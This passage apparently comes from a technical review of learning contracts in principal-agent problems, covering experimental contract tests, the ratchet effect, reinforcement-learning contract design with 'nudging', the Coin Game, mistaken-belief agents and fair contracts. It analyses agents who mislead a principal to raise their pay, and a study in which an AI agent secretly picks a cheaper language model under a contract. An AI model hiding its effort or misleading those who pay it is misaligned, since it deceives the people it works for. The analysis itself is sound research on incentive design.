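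The shift is worth 0.20 to the firm and the higher payment costs it about 0.06, so it gains about 0.14 per worker. If the firm had instead raised the payment for "fair" by 0.2, the formula predicts a shift half as large, worth 0.10. The higher payment would cost 0.08, so the firm would gain only 0.02. The firm should therefore put the extra money on "good", whose probability rises by a larger proportion. This is the likelihood-ratio rule again, now based on experimental evidence.

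The firm would need about 17,000 results under each contract to measure the two-point rise in good results with a standard error of half a point. The prediction fails if workers can choose between different kinds of effort, such as working faster and working more carefully, because another contract might shift the probabilities in a different direction. It also doesn't apply to an agent who jumps between actions. In the left-right example, testing payments of 1.1 and 1.3 would show no change in behaviour, although the principal could save money by cutting the payment to 1.

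### An agent who expects to be studied

The agent's responses in these experiments affect what he earns later, so he may have a reason to mislead the principal. Suppose the same agent faces the full 72-trial search and knows how it works. If he responds honestly, he earns about 9.1 during the search and 0.10 in each later trial. If he acts as though his switching point were 1.2, he earns about 16 during the search and 0.28 in each later trial. He turns down some profitable offers, but his refusals lead the principal to offer more in the next tests. After the search, she earns 0.32 per trial instead of 0.50. He could push the payment up to about 1.38, above which she would do better to pay nothing.

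Economists call this kind of problem the ratchet effect. An agent who reveals that the work takes him little effort gets worse terms afterwards, so he hides how easy it is.

The learning results above exclude this behaviour by assumption. Ho and colleagues assume a new worker in every round, and Ai and colleagues rule out responses that depend on the past. Bacchiocchi and colleagues allow the same agent to return, but assume he always chooses what is best for him under the current contract. Wu and colleagues' agent plans ahead within an episode but ignores how his behaviour will affect the contracts in later episodes. They argue that a single user has little influence on what a large platform learns, so each agent can be treated as if he appeared only once.

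This assumption also matters for their suggestion that a platform could ask its creators how long they worked. A creator who expects to return has a reason to lie if the answer will affect his later contracts. Helou mentions a 2025 model in which the agent may deliberately mislead the principal in this way.

With many similar agents, the principal can remove much of the temptation by dividing them into two groups and using each group's results to set the other's pay. An agent's refusals then can't raise his own pay. This works only if the groups have similar costs and do not coordinate, and it doesn't help a machine owner with only one contractor.

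## Contracts found by reinforcement learning

Searching for a switching point in each state separately takes too many trials when there are thousands of states. Reinforcement learning is another way to handle large problems. A program tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually improves its choices, usually without a guarantee about regret. Ivanov and colleagues use reinforcement learning to replace the exact solutions in their method, which alternates between solving the agent's problem and the principal's.

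They use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state, including later rewards. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the best next action. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network takes a state as input and returns an estimate for each action.

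### Learning both parties' values

The agent's choice depends on the current contract as well as the state, and there are infinitely many contracts. Ivanov and colleagues avoid learning a separate value for each one by leaving out the current payment. Let $\bar U(s,a)$ be what the agent expects from action $a$ apart from that payment, which is his continuation value minus the cost of the action. Under a contract $p$, the action is then worth

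$$\sum_o \mathcal{O}(o\mid s,a)\,p(o)+\bar U(s,a)$$

to him. The agent's network has to learn only $\bar U$. Given the outcome probabilities, the program can then calculate his response to any contract, including ones it has never tried.

The principal's network learns $Q(s,a)$, her expected payoff from inducing action $a$ in state $s$ with the cheapest contract. The algorithm finds that contract by solving the linear program from the backward recursion, with the learned values $\bar U$ in place of the agent's exact ones. After each step, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the principal's reward minus her payment, plus the value of the best action to induce in the next state. It moves $\bar U(s,a)$ towards the agent's expected payoff in the next state, including the payment due there, minus the cost of $a$.

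At the start of the two-step left-right example, fully trained networks would estimate the agent's value as 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 for left and 0.1 for right, and the principal's value as 1 for left and about 0.66 for right.

### What training requires

The linear program uses the agent's own values, so the principal needs access to them during training, which Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The agent also makes no decisions during training. The contract pays only for outcomes, but the training program picks each action to recommend, carries it out and records its cost.

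The principal would not need the agent's values if her network learned her payoff from each contract. But her payoff jumps where the agent changes his action, and a standard network can represent only continuous functions. The network in *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* can represent these jumps because it adds a separate constant in each region where its output is linear. Ivanov and colleagues suggest combining this network with their own method but did not try it.

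After training, the contracts are tested on a different agent, who calculates his exact best response. The principal cannot see this agent's values or adjust the contracts to suit him.

### Small errors and nudging

The linear program makes the agent exactly indifferent, so a small error in his estimated values can lead to a slight underpayment. In the one-shot left-right example, a slight underpayment eliminates most of the principal's payoff, while an equally slight overpayment reduces it only a little.

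Ivanov and colleagues guard against underpayment by adding a margin to each incentive constraint, a method they call nudging. If each of the agent's estimated values could be wrong by up to $E$, the difference between two of them could be wrong by up to $2E$, so they require the intended action's estimated value to be at least $2E$ higher than any other action's. In the left-right example, errors of up to 0.01 require a margin of 0.02. If the estimates happen to be exact, this margin raises the payment for L to 1.025, and the principal earns about 0.48.

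For longer problems, they show that nudging guarantees her at least

$$V^*-2D_0-\frac{2}{d}\sum_t E_t,$$

without discounting. $V^*$ is her equilibrium payoff, $D_0$ is the total error in her own values over all steps, and $E_t$ is the total error in the agent's values from step $t$ onwards. The number $d$ measures how clearly outcomes distinguish actions. For each action, the principal picks an outcome that is more likely under it than under any other action, and $d$ is the smallest of these differences in probability.

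The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows, because each $E_t$ includes the errors at all later steps. Over ten left-right tasks in a row, with an error of 0.01 in each party's values at every step, the guarantee allows a loss of about 1.6 out of a total of 5.

It also requires a suitable outcome for every action. Having at least as many outcomes as actions does not guarantee this, although Ivanov and colleagues state that it does. The action "middle", which failed Wu and colleagues' inducibility condition, has no suitable outcome. Adding a third outcome that is equally likely after every action would provide enough outcomes to meet Ivanov and colleagues' condition, but "middle" would still have no suitable one.

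### Random game trees

Ivanov and colleagues tested the method, without nudging, on a simulated project with ten stages. At each stage the agent either exerts effort, which leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9, or does nothing, which leads to a bad one with probability 0.9. Each outcome leads to a different branch of the project, so there are 1,023 states. The cost of effort and the value of success are random in each state and average 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. In equilibrium, the principal pays for effort in about 60% of states.

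They generated three such projects and trained the networks five times on each. Each training run covered 160,000 steps, or 16,000 passes through the project. When they tested the contracts on a best-responding agent, the principal earned within 1–2% of her equilibrium payoff. She recommended the optimal action in about 90% of states.

They suggest that most of the mistakes were in states that the agent rarely reaches. The structure of the tree supports this, because one of the two outcomes has probability 0.9 at each stage, whatever the agent plans to do. Ten of the 512 final states therefore account for 77% of visits, and the networks could be wrong about hundreds of the others without reducing the principal's payoff much.

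It is harder to explain why the agent followed her recommendations so well. If his estimated values were as likely to be too low as too high, she would underpay him in about half the states where she wanted effort. In the one-shot left-right example, tiny errors of this kind would reduce her payoff by 44%. Ivanov and colleagues do not report how often the test agent followed the recommendations in these projects. The networks may have tended to set payments too high, or the test may have treated near-ties as ties.

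The project is simple so that the results could be compared with an exact solution, which the backward recursion can find by solving 2,046 small linear programs. The experiment therefore shows that the learned contracts can be accurate, but not that the method works on problems too large to solve exactly.

### The Coin Game

For a larger problem, Ivanov and colleagues used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it, and a coin of the other colour is worth 0.2. Each agent maximizes its own score by taking every coin it can, but their joint score is higher if each takes only coins of its own colour. The principal wants the highest joint score and pays as little as possible to get it.

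Here the principal sees both agents' actions and pays for them directly, so the experiment does not test whether she can infer or motivate hidden effort. The learned contracts matched the best joint score with payments of just over 30% of that score. New agents trained from scratch under these contracts followed the recommendations in about 80–90% of states. Paying each agent a fixed share of the score, with the same total spending, worked much less well.

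The experiment provides some evidence for nudging. On a three-by-three grid, the new agents scored less than the best joint result because they could gain 5–10% by ignoring the recommendations. When Ivanov and colleagues raised the payments by 10% of the joint score, the agents reached that result and followed the recommendations about 90% of the time instead of 80%.

### Agents who misjudge the transitions

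All these agents know the true transition probabilities. The version of the backward recursion that Yılmaz and colleagues use is for an agent who may be wrong about them. Let $P^A$ be the probabilities he believes in and $P$ the true ones. With two actions, each unit that the principal actually expects to spend on state $s'$ buys

$$\frac{P^A(s'\mid a)-P^A(s'\mid a')}{P(s'\mid a)}$$

units of incentive. If he is well informed, this can never be more than 1. If he is mistaken, it can be much larger, and she may spend less than his effort costs him.

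Suppose the left-right example has a third outcome N, which has a true probability of 0.02 after either action. L has probability 0.88 after left and 0.1 after right. To motivate a well-informed agent to go left, the principal pays 1.03 for L, at an average cost of 0.90. Another agent wrongly believes that going left gives N with probability 0.22 and L with probability 0.68. The principal can motivate him by paying 4 for N and nothing for the other outcomes. He expects to gain 0.08 but loses 0.72 on average, because her average payment is only 0.08 and his effort costs 0.8.

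This helps explain why, in the 20 random problems described earlier, principals facing a mistaken agent promised more but paid less. Yılmaz and colleagues measure promised payments by summing every entry in the contract, so a large payment for a transition that almost never happens counts in full. They also cap each payment at 2. In the example, the cap would limit the payment for N, so the principal would also have to pay 0.69 for L, and her average cost would be 0.65.

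The agent never corrects his beliefs, even though he sees every transition. In the learning experiments, the average divergence between the true probabilities and his beliefs is about 0.4. Ten transitions would favour the true probabilities over his beliefs by a factor of about 60 on average. If the agent kept any record of what happened, the principal could not expect such mistakes to last.

In these experiments, the principal does not know what the agent believes. She starts with 300 candidate sets of beliefs and considers each equally likely. Before each of 200 episodes, she draws one candidate at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and offers the best contract for it. She then updates the probabilities by comparing the agent's actions with the actions each candidate predicts.

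When the candidates included the agent's true beliefs, the principal identified them in three-step episodes. In one-step episodes she sometimes did not, because she saw too few of his choices to tell similar candidates apart. Small errors about his beliefs could still cause her large losses. When his true beliefs were not among the candidates, she lost less if more of the candidates were close to them, but she did not settle on a single candidate.

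The principal sees the agent's actions here too, although she pays him for the next state. Seeing the actions makes learning much easier, because each candidate predicts a definite action and a single wrong prediction rules it out. If she saw only the next state, L or R, in the original left-right example, one L would make a candidate that predicts left just nine times as likely as one that predicts right. She knows the true transition probabilities, so she could in principle learn from the states alone, but Yılmaz and colleagues leave hidden actions to future work. They also give no theoretical guarantee for the method.

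### One contract for agents of different ability

In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) consider two agents who differ in a hidden trait that multiplies the reward each collects. The principal must offer both the same share of the reward, but she can change that share from state to state. She gives up some profit to make everyone's wealth, including her own, more equal.

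The principal and agents all learn by trial and error, but the principal must learn more slowly. Otherwise she would cut the share to zero before the agents learned to reject bad offers. The table compares three kinds of principal in a version of the Coin Game and in Gather-Trade-Build, where agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. An equality score of 1 means the principal and both agents end up equally wealthy.

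| Principal | Coin Game: total wealth | Equality | Gather-Trade-Build: total wealth | Equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises her own profit | 3.4 | 0.20 | 134.5 | 0.85 |
| Always gives the agents two thirds | 45.5 | 0.95 | 180.7 | 0.92 |
| Avoids inequality, weight 1 | 45.5 | 0.99 | 152.3 | 0.92 |
| Avoids inequality, weight 0.1 | not tested | not tested | 306.4 | 0.91 |

Tłuczek and colleagues conclude that fairness need not reduce efficiency. The Coin Game results support this, because total wealth is as high as with a fixed share and more evenly distributed. The evidence from Gather-Trade-Build is weaker. With a weight of 0.1, total wealth is much higher than with a fixed share but no more evenly distributed, and results varied widely between the five training runs.

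The contract bases payment on rewards rather than actions, so in that sense the actions are hidden. But every action except rejecting the contract costs the agent the same, so he cannot lower his costs by secretly choosing a different one. If he accepts a constant share of the rewards, the size of the share does not change which actions earn him the most. The principal has to deal with the agents' unequal abilities and persuade them to take part, but she does not have to pay for effort she cannot see.

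### Learning from results alone

In a one-shot task, a principal can learn a good contract without seeing the agent's effort. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an AI agent that answers questions for a share of the value of its correct answers. The agent secretly chooses a cheap or an expensive language model and decides how much computation to buy. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and learned only from her own payoffs. The agent had finished learning before these rounds began.

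For one pair of models on mathematics questions, Sreenivas and Larson's formulas predict that the agent switches to the better model when his share reaches 0.37. On their fitted curves, the principal's payoff, measured in percentage points of accuracy, then jumps from about 30 to about 45, the most she can earn. She learned to offer a share close to the predicted best one. But she had only one number to choose, and the agent's actions never affected later states.

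In the ten-stage projects, a principal who saw only outcomes would have to search for a switching point in each of the 1,023 states. The earlier search, with the same outcome probabilities, took 72 trials. She would have to hold later contracts fixed while she searched at one stage, so each pass through the project would give her one useful trial. Searching every state would take at least 74,000 passes, nearly five times as many as Ivanov and colleagues used when the actions and costs were visible.

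That is feasible in a simulation, but the costs in these projects are independent from state to state, so she could learn nothing about one state from the others. A neural network could save her many trials if similar states had similar costs. None of these experiments tests whether it can do so when the principal sees only the states.
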